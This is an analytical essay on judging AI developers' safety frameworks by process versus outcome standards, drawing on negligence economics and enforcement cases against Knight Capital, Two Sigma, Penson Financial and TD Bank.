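# Process standards and outcome standards for judging AI developers' safety commitments

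## Safety commitments and the two ways to judge them

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. Since 2023 these companies and several others have published policies, called safety frameworks, on severe risks from their most capable models. A safety framework describes how the company tests for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, how it guards its models, and when it will hold one back.

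One way to judge whether a developer has lived up to its safety framework is to check whether it designed adequate procedures and followed them. The other is to check whether harm occurred or whether risk stayed below some level. The verdicts can differ, because a company can do everything it promised and still have a disaster, or be careless and get through the year without incident. Regulators in finance, data protection and industrial safety have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of the law in those fields depends on whether a company's procedures were "reasonably designed". Lawmakers have started to write similar duties for AI developers.

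### What a safety framework contains

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025, and that most risk management in the field was still voluntary.

The documents vary in length and ambition but share most of their parts. METR, the research nonprofit that first proposed such frameworks, compared twelve of them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve describe safeguards on deployment, nine define capability thresholds, and nine give conditions under which the company would stop a release. METR found no such conditions in the frameworks of Magic, Cohere and NVIDIA.

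A capability threshold describes something a model might be able to do that would call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability if it could open unprecedented ones. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, and Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a model with High capability, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in September 2026, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model was the first to reach that level in cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could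 find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

Developers find out whether a model has crossed a threshold by running evaluations, which are tests of specific dangerous abilities. Testers can easily underestimate a model by prompting it badly, so seven of the twelve frameworks include a commitment to draw out the model's full ability. Timing matters too. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies, includes light tests at each doubling of effective compute (a measure of training effort) and a full assessment before a model goes on the market. For the most capable models, the full assessment is repeated every six months, with some exceptions.

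The safeguards are of two broad kinds. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Deployment measures limit what users, or the model itself, can do. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, groups the company's measures by stage: sealed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model internally, and protection against misuse once the public can use it.

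The last step is the decision to release, delay or halt. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic's framework leaves such a pause to the company's discretion, except in certain scenarios that depend on what its competitors are doing.

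### Promises about procedures, results and disclosure

The promises in these documents differ in what would count as breaking them. Amazon's framework makes a promise about procedure. When evaluations show that a model has crossed a critical threshold, "the development team will apply appropriate safeguards", as quoted by METR. An outsider with access to the records could check whether Amazon ran the evaluations and what the team did next. Amazon does not specify what level of safety the safeguards must reach, but the word "appropriate" leaves room to argue about whether they were good enough.

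OpenAI promises a result in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. It commits not to deploy its very capable models until it has built "safeguards to sufficiently minimize the associated risks of severe harm". The framework may soon change, since OpenAI had begun to rewrite it by August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). (Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models online.) But OpenAI was still applying the framework's thresholds when it classified Astra in September.

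It is hard to know whether a risk is sufficiently small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary from April 2025, calls the High standard very vague and says of the safeguards against misuse that "it's very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The complaint is fair, and it applies to most promises about risk levels, because there is no agreed way to measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Safety frameworks usually get around this by letting the company decide. In METR's template, development or release "proceeds only when corresponding risk is deemed acceptable". Because of the word "deemed", a company that sincerely judges a risk acceptable and turns out to be badly wrong has still kept this promise, though it would have broken a promise to keep the risk low. Much of what looks like a commitment to results in safety frameworks is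 therefore a commitment to a decision procedure.

A commitment to disclosure is easier to check, at least on its face, because disclosure is best thought of as a procedure whose product is public. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since July, includes the commitment "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months." One such report is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August. Anyone can confirm that the report exists, but its contents are harder to confirm. They form a chain of numbered claims, one of which is that the expected harm from known misalignment (behaviour at odds with what the developer intended) is low.

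Anthropic used to promise a result as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the earliest version combined this commitment with a promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place in time, and with procedural promises such as appointing an officer responsible for the policy. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy, which now sets out what the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk low but says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The company's stated reason is a collective action problem: if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections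 would set the pace. The policy's remaining firm commitments are mostly to publish, review and report.

OpenAI has also moved towards process standards, at least in its new proposals. Its September 2026 paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Ideally, this would be a full safety case, which is an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. A requirement to write a safety case is a process standard, even though the argument in it is about an outcome.

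### Process standards, outcome standards and three things that can go wrong

A process standard is a rule that a company meets by having and following adequate procedures, whether or not harm occurs. Under an outcome standard, a company is judged by results, either the harm it caused or a measured level of risk. For example, a speed limit for trucks is a process standard, and a rule that the trucking company pays for every crash is an outcome standard.

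Legal process standards commonly require procedures to be "reasonably designed" to prevent violations, which does not mean they must prevent every one. A violation is therefore evidence against the procedures, but neither a violation nor a year without one proves whether they were reasonably designed.

Standards also differ in who writes the rule. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. This creates a self-written standard, a legal duty whose content is the company's own policy. The European Union's Code of Practice lists what a signatory's framework must contain, so it is closer to a baseline standard, a minimum that the state sets for everyone.

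Under a process standard, a company can fail in two ways, neither of which requires that harm occurred. In a design failure, the written procedure could not have worked even if everyone had followed it. In an implementation failure, the written procedure was adequate but the company did not carry it out.

In October 2024, Anthropic reported real implementation failures in a review of its first year under its own policy. The review is on Anthropic's (2026) public page of policy updates. The company finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as letting it write out its reasoning or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk and said the three-day delay had made the tests better.

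| Case | Design failure | Implementation failure | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer's only biological test is a written quiz, which cannot detect practical help in a laboratory. Staff run it on schedule, and nobody misuses the model. | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic completes evaluations three days late and finds minimal risk. | No | Yes | No |
| Staff carry out a sound procedure in full. An attacker finds a new way past the safeguards and does damage. | No | No | Yes |

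A regulator who looks only at harm would act only in the last case, while one who applies a process standard would act in the first two but not the last. An outcome standard based on the level of risk falls between these, since the quiz in the first row may well leave the risk too high even though nobody has been harmed.

Real cases don't always fit into one category of the grid. Anthropic's early policy also called for evaluations to include a buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale, but in one area the company had not designed its tests to establish that buffer. It explained that current techniques could not make such predictions confidently, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. This looks like poor implementation, because staff had not done what the policy called for, but it is also a fault of design, because nobody knew how to do it. Anthropic dealt with its late evaluations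 partly by extending the interval from three months to six in the new version of its policy. Its reason was that rushed testing is poor testing, which may be right, but the company was extending a deadline that it had itself missed.

### When a precaution is due

Words such as "adequate" and "reasonable" need a clear meaning, or a company could satisfy a process standard with any procedure. The best-known attempt to define them comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a barge dispute decided by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

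On January 4, 1944, the barge *Anna C*, loaded with flour, lay at a Manhattan pier with five other barges moored outside her. Men from a tug adjusted her lines and cast off another line that helped hold the group. All six barges broke loose and drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole near the bottom of the *Anna C*, and she soon sank. Two nearby tugs with pumps could have kept her afloat, but nobody knew she was leaking because the bargee, the man in charge of her, had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier. The question was whether the owner should bear part of the loss from the sinking, even though the bargee's absence had not set the barge adrift.

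Judge Learned Hand reviewed a century of decisions and found no general rule on absent bargees. He proposed that the owner's duty depends on three quantities: the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Under this rule, known as the Hand formula, the owner is at fault if B is less than P multiplied by L. Hand did not assign figures to these quantities. He cited the short January days, the wartime bustle and the constant shifting of barges, and held that it was fair to require a bargee aboard during daylight working hours. He left the owner with a third of the sinking damages. He did not decide whether a bargee had to be aboard at night, when he thought harbour custom might govern.

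As Hand wrote it, the formula fits a precaution that removes the danger altogether. Most precautions only reduce the danger, so a precaution is due if it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The economist Steven Shavell formalized this idea in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Let *x* be the cost of care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident given that care, and *l* the loss if one happens. The efficient level of care minimizes *x + p(x)l*. At that point, one more dollar of care would prevent one dollar of expected harm.

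Courts have two main rules for making injurers pay. Strict liability is an outcome standard, under which a company pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, the company pays only if it took less than due care, which Shavell sets at the efficient level. Negligence is close to a process standard, except that a negligence claim requires a victim. The late evaluations in the grid could breach a regulator's process standard, but no one could sue the developer for negligence over them because no one was hurt.

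### Companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause

In Shavell's model, both rules lead a company to take the same care if it can pay for all the damage it does and considers only its average costs. The rules lead to different levels of care when the possible harm exceeds the company's assets. Lawyers call such a company judgment proof. Shavell observes that it treats any liability above its assets as if it were equal to them. For example, someone with $30,000 views a $100,000 judgment the same way as a $30,000 one.

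Suppose that a developer can spend $15 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $10 billion harm from 1% to 0.5%. (The figures are invented.) The precaution reduces expected annual harm from $100 million to $50 million, so the Hand formula requires it. The developer can lose at most its $2 billion in assets.

| Expected yearly cost | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
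|---|---|---|
| To society as a whole | $100 million | $65 million |
| To the company under strict liability | $20 million | $25 million |
| To the company under negligence | $20 million | $15 million |

Under strict liability, the company skips the precaution, because halving a 1% chance of losing $2 billion saves it an expected $10 million, which is less than the precaution's $15 million cost. Under negligence, it takes the precaution, because a careful company owes nothing when an accident happens. Spending $15 million therefore removes the whole $20 million of expected liability. Shavell calls this the sharpness of incentives under negligence, and it is the main economic argument for judging a company of limited means by the care it takes.

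The advantage holds only over a certain range of assets. With these numbers, negligence begins to work once the company has $1.5 billion, since 1% of that is $15 million, and strict liability begins to work at $3 billion. Below $1.5 billion the company ignores both rules. Shavell proved the same result in general for injurers with very small assets.

A further limit seems more serious for frontier AI. Once the possible harm exceeds a company's assets, making it larger doesn't change how much the company will spend to prevent it. Anthropic's framework considers weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. If the harm in the example rises to $10 trillion, halving its probability is worth $50 billion a year to society. The $2 billion company will still pay no more than $20 million to do so, under negligence or any other rule that waits for the accident. Shavell lists several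 possible remedies, including compulsory insurance and direct regulation of safety. A regulator has a great advantage here because it can act before any harm occurs. If inspectors were sure to notice that the $15 million precaution was missing, a yearly fine of $16 million would be enough to make the company take it, and the company could afford the fine. But Shavell cautions that such regulation can be only as good as the authority's ability to work out which precautions to require.

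Economists have also disputed the comparison between the two rules. Shavell assumed that care takes effort but leaves the company's assets untouched, and he thought this simplification unimportant. *On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper with nearly the same title as his, reverses his ranking by showing that strict liability can produce more care than negligence when care costs money. This is because a company that may lose everything in an accident is partly spending funds it would have lost anyway. In the example above, this lowers the expected cost of taking the precaution under strict liability only from $25 million to about $24.9 million, still well above $20 million. The objection should matter more where precautions use up a large share of a company's assets.

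Negligence has another gap, which Shavell acknowledged. A standard of care governs how a company runs a dangerous activity, but largely not whether it starts one. A careful company does not pay for the harm that remains, so it has too little reason to ask whether it should be in the business at all. Suppose the developer's model earns $40 million a year before any of these costs. After paying for the precaution, the company is $25 million ahead and continues, while the rest of society bears an expected loss of $50 million.

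All of this assumes that a court can establish, after an accident, whether the company took the precaution and whether it was the one required. If courts detect a missing precaution only some of the time, the expected cost of skipping it falls in proportion. In the example, the company starts to skip the precaution once courts miss more than a quarter of cases. Courts can also wrongly find a careful company negligent. If they did so half the time, the company's expected cost would rise to $20 million, and it would no longer gain anything by taking the precaution.

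Evidence of care was simple in the barge case, because the bargee was either aboard or ashore. It is much harder for outsiders to see how carefully a company tests an AI model. The public learned from Anthropic itself that some of its early evaluations lacked basic techniques. This difficulty explains the interest in independent assessment, in which an outside party checks whether a company's procedures exist, are followed and work. Anthropic now commits to commissioning a third-party review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Its framework separately provides for outside experts to examine the reasoning in a risk report, but requires this only if the company's oversight trust requests it, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model able to automate AI research.

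## Trading software at Knight Capital and Two Sigma

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has long used the phrase "reasonably designed" in its rules. Two of its enforcement cases concern companies that let software trade faster than any person could check. Knight Capital, a broker, lost more than $460 million after a faulty software update in August 2012. Two Sigma, an investment manager, settled with the SEC in January 2025 after leaving its trading models open to unauthorized changes for more than four years. In both cases, the SEC already knew the outcome when it decided whether the company's procedures had been good enough.

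### What the two rules require

Knight's case arose under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010 for brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires such a broker to have controls and procedures "reasonably designed to manage the financial, regulatory, and other risks" of this access. The rule specifies some of these controls, which must reject orders that would take a customer or the broker itself past a preset limit on credit or capital, and orders that appear to be mistakes or duplicates. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

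The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the rule, lets brokers vary the details of their controls. A broker that handles only retail customers may need different controls from one that serves high-frequency traders. But because losses build up quickly in electronic markets, the financial controls must be automatic and act before an order reaches the exchange. A broker that only watches its positions and reacts afterwards does not comply, even if its staff are attentive. The SEC called the required controls a "uniform baseline standard".

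The compliance rule, 206(4)-7, dates from 2003 and applies to investment advisers, which manage money for clients. As reproduced in FindLaw's *Compliance procedures and practices* (2025), the rule makes it unlawful for an adviser to give investment advice unless it adopts and implements written procedures reasonably designed to prevent violations of the Investment Advisers Act. The adviser must also put a chief compliance officer in charge of the procedures and review at least once a year whether they are adequate and whether staff are carrying them out effectively. The rule therefore covers failures in both the design and the implementation of the procedures.

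In the adopting release, *Compliance Programs of Investment Companies and Investment Advisers*, the SEC reasoned that advisers were too varied for a single list of required procedures. It instead named ten topics that it expected them to cover where relevant, such as trading practices and the protection of client assets. Each adviser writes most of the content itself and must then implement it, which brings the rule close to a self-written standard. But the SEC can also challenge the policy as inadequate, so an adviser cannot comply just by writing an easy policy and following it.

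Neither rule requires the SEC to prove harm. The SEC said explicitly that an adviser's inadequate procedures are a violation "independent of any other securities law violation", so that it can act before clients lose money. An early commentary published by the Federalist Society, a legal association, described the rule for advisers as possibly the most important the SEC had ever made for them, although it was "procedural rather than substantive".

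The text of the rules doesn't mention intent either. The SEC did find that Knight had broken the market access rule "willfully", but in securities law this requires only that the company knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which settled the case, traces the accident back nine years. Knight's order router, SMARS, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its functions, Power Peg, relied on a counter that stopped the small orders once the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. After that, Power Peg,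 if activated, would keep sending small orders even when the customer's order was complete.

In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, due to start on August 1. Its engineers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, or software setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. From July 27 staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician missed one. No one else checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. The flag now activated the new code on seven servers but still activated Power Peg on the eighth.

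The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, when a Knight system began sending automatic emails that mentioned the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they arrived. Staff had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it cost Knight any money.

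When trading began, the eighth server started sending orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this on to the router. Senior staff saw large positions building up in an internal account. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected the limit to the router, so the orders kept going out. The monitoring tool staff were watching did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

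Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technology team looked for the problem while the router kept trading. The team removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which worsened the problem because the flag then activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades covering 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. Knight made its loss getting out of these positions. The prices of 37 stocks also moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the volume, so some other investors got worse prices than they should have and some got better ones.

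### What was missing, and who should have noticed

The SEC's findings are mostly about controls that Knight did not have, rather than the technician's mistake. When a company has no procedure for a serious risk, the fault is best counted as one of design, since staff have nothing to carry out. The SEC did not sort its findings into design and implementation, but most of them are fairly clearly about design.

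| What the SEC found at Knight | Kind of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No check comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it | Design | Knight's other checks came earlier and could not catch an error that began inside the router. |
| No company-wide capital limit able to block orders | Design | The monitoring tool could show a position but could not stop a trade. |
| No written procedure for installing code on the router or retesting old code | Design | Staff had no procedure to follow, although other groups at Knight had written ones. |
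| No guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system | Design | Staff had to improvise during live trading. |
| Regular reviews that never considered a router malfunction | Mostly design | The written review procedures left out important controls, and staff disagreed about what some of them required. |
| An incomplete written description of the controls | Implementation | Knight set out to write one but was still adding a major trading desk a year after the deadline. |
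| A defective certificate from the chief executive | Implementation | A drafting error changed what he was certifying, and nobody noticed. |

The design failures allowed the loss to happen, while the implementation failures were largely matters of paperwork. An inspector who checked only whether Knight followed its own procedures would have missed most of the important failures. Knight's compliance department made roughly that check in 2011. It listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that the company satisfied the rule, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned.

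In the faulty certificate, Knight's chief executive stated that the company had "processes" in place to comply with the rule. He believed he was certifying that its controls did comply, and the SEC accepted that the mistake was unintentional. It still found a violation, because having processes does not mean that they are reasonably designed. Many corporate assurances about safety, in AI and elsewhere, likewise state only that processes exist.

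The Hand formula would easily have justified having a second technician check the installation. If only one installation in 10,000 would go this badly without a second check (an invented figure), a check that reliably caught the mistake would have been worth $46,000 each time, and it would have taken perhaps an hour. Knight bore the $460 million loss itself, so it already had the incentive that strict liability aims to create, yet it skipped the check. Economic models of liability assume that a company weighs its risks, but nobody at Knight seems to have considered this one.

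Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, and accepted a censure and a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss. It also had to pay an independent consultant to review its software development and trading controls and recommend changes. Knight could propose alternatives, but had to accept the consultant's recommendations if the two could not agree. The consultant then had to certify that the controls were reasonably designed, and return within 180 days to check how Knight was carrying them out. To protect the consultant's independence, Knight could not dismiss the firm without the SEC staff's approval or give it other work for two years afterwards. This review was much stricter than those most companies choose for themselves.

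### Known weaknesses at Two Sigma

Nobody at Knight had realized that the old code could run without stopping, but Two Sigma's staff knew about the weakness in their company's systems. Two Sigma is a New York firm that manages client money with computer models that forecast prices and largely determine what its funds buy and sell. According to the SEC's order of January 2025, employees had recognized by March 2019 at the latest that staff could change how some of these models behaved without anyone's approval. Two Sigma did not deal with this vulnerability until August 2023.

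In the meantime, one employee made unauthorized changes to more than a dozen models. The changes led Two Sigma to make investments for its clients that it would not otherwise have made. Some funds did better as a result and others did worse. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the affected funds and accounts during the SEC's investigation and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

The employee broke Two Sigma's rules, and in many settings a company could plausibly present itself as the victim of such a person. That was very hard for Two Sigma to do because its staff had already identified how the harm could happen. Companies that skip a precaution can often argue that they could not have known how likely or serious the harm was, but this knowledge undercut that argument too. The precaution was to limit who could alter a model, which is ordinary practice in software. Two Sigma later repaid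 its clients $165 million, so it would be hard to argue that the precaution was too expensive.

Knowing about a gap also prolongs the failure, because the company decides again each month to leave it open, whereas an unnoticed gap may be a single oversight. The compliance rule requires the adviser to review its procedures every year, which makes these decisions hard to avoid. At least four such reviews must have fallen due between March 2019 and August 2023, and each was an occasion to close the gap or record a reason for leaving it.

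Known weaknesses also count against companies in other fields, as in the case over TD Bank's anti-money-laundering programme. A company may therefore prefer not to look for faults if finding them makes its legal position worse. The SEC's rules partly guard against this by making the review compulsory, and Knight's case suggests that a shallow review does not protect a company. The SEC found Knight's reviews inadequate because they had not considered the router.

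It is less clear how specific the knowledge has to be. Knight had a warning of sorts in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test after the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight repaired that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticized this response as too narrow because Knight had not asked whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The criticism seems right, but it holds Knight to a more demanding standard than the one applied to Two Sigma, which had failed to repair a fault its staff had already found.

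The penalties are hard to compare. Two Sigma's penalty was more than half the sum it repaid, making it proportionally far larger than Knight's. But Two Sigma's clients had lost money, whereas Knight had mainly hurt itself. Two Sigma's settlement also covered a breach of its duty to clients and a violation of whistleblower protection rules.

### The defence for supervisors

The SEC also charged Two Sigma with failing to supervise the employee who changed the models. American securities law includes a defence to that charge that amounts to a process standard for managers. Lundy and DeLange (2018), two lawyers writing for compliance officers, quote the statute, under which a supervisor is not liable for someone else's violation if two conditions are met. The company must have had procedures, and a system for applying them, that could reasonably be expected to prevent and detect such a violation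 "insofar as practicable". The supervisor must also have carried out his or her own duties under those procedures, with no reasonable cause to believe that others were ignoring them.

The defence stops blame for a violation from passing automatically to the people in charge, but it does not excuse the violation. It would have been of little use to Two Sigma, because a company whose staff have found a way around its controls can hardly expect those controls to stop someone from using it. A manager can also lose the protection after learning that staff are ignoring a sound procedure. In 1993, SEC Commissioner Mary Schapiro said supervision cases were among the toughest the agency handled, partly because it was hard to work out what was fair.

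A case against two executives of Penson Financial Services shows that even a long run of violations may not be enough to make a chief executive liable. Penson was one of the largest American clearing firms, which complete trades for other brokers. If a customer sold shares that Penson had lent out, and the shares were not returned in time, SEC rules gave Penson until the market opened on the sixth business day after the trade to buy or borrow replacements. Between 2008 and 2011 it missed that deadline at least 1,500 times. The head of the lending department knew about the deadline but chose procedures that put off buying or borrowing replacements until the afternoon.

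The SEC's enforcement staff argued that Penson's chief executive, Charles Yancey, had failed to supervise that department head and the chief compliance officer, Thomas Delaney. After a hearing with about 600 exhibits, the administrative judge in the SEC's *In the Matter of Thomas R. Delaney II and Charles W. Yancey* (2015) found that Yancey had not failed reasonably to supervise either man. The judge also found that Delaney had been a cause of some of the violations and ordered him to pay $20,000. Under an outcome standard applied to everyone in charge, the 1,500 violations would have been enough to hold Yancey liable too.

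### Judging the design by the accident

Critics nevertheless suspect that the SEC often reasons backwards, from a bad result to a bad procedure. In June 2015, SEC commissioner Daniel Gallagher published a statement explaining his vote against two settlements that held chief compliance officers responsible. Simpson Thacher's *SEC Statements and Recent Enforcement Actions Send Mixed Messages to CCOs* (2015) quotes his complaint of a "trend toward strict liability" for such officers. According to Stinson's *Gallagher*, he also feared that compliance officers would avoid taking ownership of their company's procedures, in case the SEC then held them responsible for what others did.

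Another commissioner, Luis Aguilar, publicly disagreed with Gallagher, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC members split on whether agency unfairly targets compliance officers*. The SEC's enforcement chief, Andrew Ceresney, later described when the agency would charge compliance officers. His list, in McGuireWoods' *SEC Enforcement Chief Andrew Ceresney Discusses CCO Liability* (2015), includes misleading the SEC's staff and a "wholesale failure" to do the job, neither of which is strict liability. One of the settlements Gallagher opposed also fits his description poorly. An employee of SFX, an advisory firm, had allegedly stolen from clients, but the SEC also alleged that the compliance officer had not done the yearly review. That omission would have broken the rule even if nobody had stolen anything.

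The Knight order supports the critics' case more strongly. The SEC wrote that the missing controls had left Knight vulnerable "as evidenced by the events of August 1". It then listed precautions that could have prevented the loss: a double check of the installation, a system for acting on the emails, and a retest of Power Peg in 2005. Investigators can write a list like this after almost any accident, because once they know the cause they can name a step that would have prevented it. Experiments have found that people judge the same decision more harshly when they know it ended badly.

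Some items on the SEC's list look obvious only in hindsight. Knight skipped the retest five years before the market access rule existed. The emails seem damning now, but it is hard to tell whether a sensible person would have singled them out at the time, because the order does not include the number of such messages staff received on an ordinary day.

The central findings do not depend on hindsight, however. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2010, 21 months before Knight's accident, it described an algorithm that malfunctions and sends out 1,000 orders a second. It calculated that if nobody noticed for two minutes, the broker could have placed 120,000 orders worth $720 million. For this reason, it required automatic limits on orders, and it specifically mentioned duplicates. Knight needed only to accept that its router might someday malfunction and to have a control that would stop the orders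 whatever the cause, without foreseeing that a technician would miss a server or that old code would run again.

The SEC also dated Knight's violation from July 14, 2011, the day brokers first had to comply with the rule and more than a year before the accident. On this view, Knight would have been in breach even if the eighth server had received its update. It seems fair to expect more of a company whose mistakes could do so much damage. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* quotes Ceresney, who said the "potential massive impact of control breakdowns" justified holding brokers to high standards.

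The critics' best remaining point is about which companies get charged. Knight's was the first case the SEC brought under the market access rule (SEC 2013). By the SEC's own account, Knight had been in breach for a year, and the agency could have acted at any time that year, but it acted only after the loss. Other brokers may well have had routers that were no better protected. If so, the SEC judged Knight by a process standard but singled it out because of the accident.

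## TD Bank's anti-money-laundering programme

The SEC charged Knight only after its accident, but bank regulators can act earlier because their examiners regularly check how large banks guard against money laundering, the disguising of criminal proceeds as lawful income. TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, went through such examinations for a decade while leaving most of its transactions unmonitored. In October 2024 it pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay four agencies a total of $3.1 billion, according to ABA Banking Journal's *TD Bank agrees to pay $3.1 billion to resolve AML allegations* (2024).

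### What the law requires of a bank

The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, as amended, requires banks to watch for criminal money and report it to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), which settled FinCEN's case against TD, sets out the main duties. A bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days. It must also file a suspicious activity report if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves illegal funds, is designed to evade the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. This report is generally due within 30 days after the bank detects the relevant facts.

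To find this activity, a bank must run a programme with five parts: internal policies and controls, independent testing, a responsible officer, staff training, and checks on customers. The checks include working out each customer's normal business so that staff can notice departures from it. FinCEN's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) quotes a 2021 amendment under which these programmes should be "reasonably designed to assure and monitor compliance" with the Act. NYU Compliance & Enforcement reported that TD's main examiner, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), found in nearly the same words that the bank had no such programme.

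A bank can comply with the programme rule even if a criminal uses its services. FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, and that a programme can be effective without preventing every minor misuse. But a bank must report whatever it had reason to suspect, and it can be guilty of laundering if its staff take part. To impose a civil penalty, FinCEN must show that the bank acted wilfully, which includes acting with reckless disregard.

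### $18.3 trillion of unmonitored transactions

Staff at a large bank cannot review every payment, so software checks transactions against rules called scenarios. A scenario might flag any account that receives more than a certain sum within five days. Analysts review each alert and decide whether to investigate further or file a report. The software will never flag a suspicious payment if no scenario covers that type of payment.

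TD's monitoring software did not cover most types of payment. According to the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD accepted as part of its plea, the software excluded domestic transfers through the automated clearing house (the network that carries wages and bill payments), most checks, and transfers between TD accounts. From January 2018 to April 2024, it missed 92% of transactions (14.6 billion) and 74% of transaction value ($18.3 trillion). Most of the missed transactions were presumably innocent, but TD had begun to limit its coverage in 2008 and never systematically reviewed that decision. In 2012, 2019 and 2020, employees proposed monitoring domestic transfers, without success.

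Adding a scenario did not always help. In 2017 TD began to offer Zelle, a service for sending money by phone. Three years later it added Zelle payments to two scenarios built for wire transfers. These flagged personal accounts that received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days, but TD limited personal Zelle activity to $10,000 in any thirty days, so in practice Zelle activity could not trigger them. In 2021 TD executives told OCC examiners that the bank was conducting "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle. This was true, and the scenarios were running as written, but they were clearly badly designed.

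Other gaps came from plans that TD delayed or never carried out. In 2011 TD switched off several scenarios for large cash transactions by businesses, intending to recalibrate and restore them, but they stayed off until late 2022. Annual examinations are also of limited use if examiners accept the same promise three years in a row. The OCC told TD in 2015 to improve its monitoring of high-risk customers, and TD said in 2017, 2018 and 2019 that it was developing new scenarios, but it never introduced them.

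### The flat budget

TD had received far more warnings than Two Sigma. The OCC, the bank's internal auditors and three outside consultants had criticized its monitoring. TD had also paid $37.5 million in penalties in 2013 after failing to report about $900 million in suspicious activity linked to a Ponzi scheme.

The main reason TD did not fix its monitoring was cost. Senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", expecting each department's budget to stay level from year to year. According to the Department of Justice, spending on the US anti-money-laundering programme was lower in fiscal year 2021 than in 2018, although the bank's profits rose by about 26% over the same period. In their self-assessments, the two executives in charge of the programme listed staying within the flat budget as an achievement. In 2019 one of them emailed the executive responsible for the budget about the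 bank's "historical underspend" on compliance, but the budget then stayed essentially flat. FinCEN found that TD had knowingly spent an order of magnitude less than its peers.

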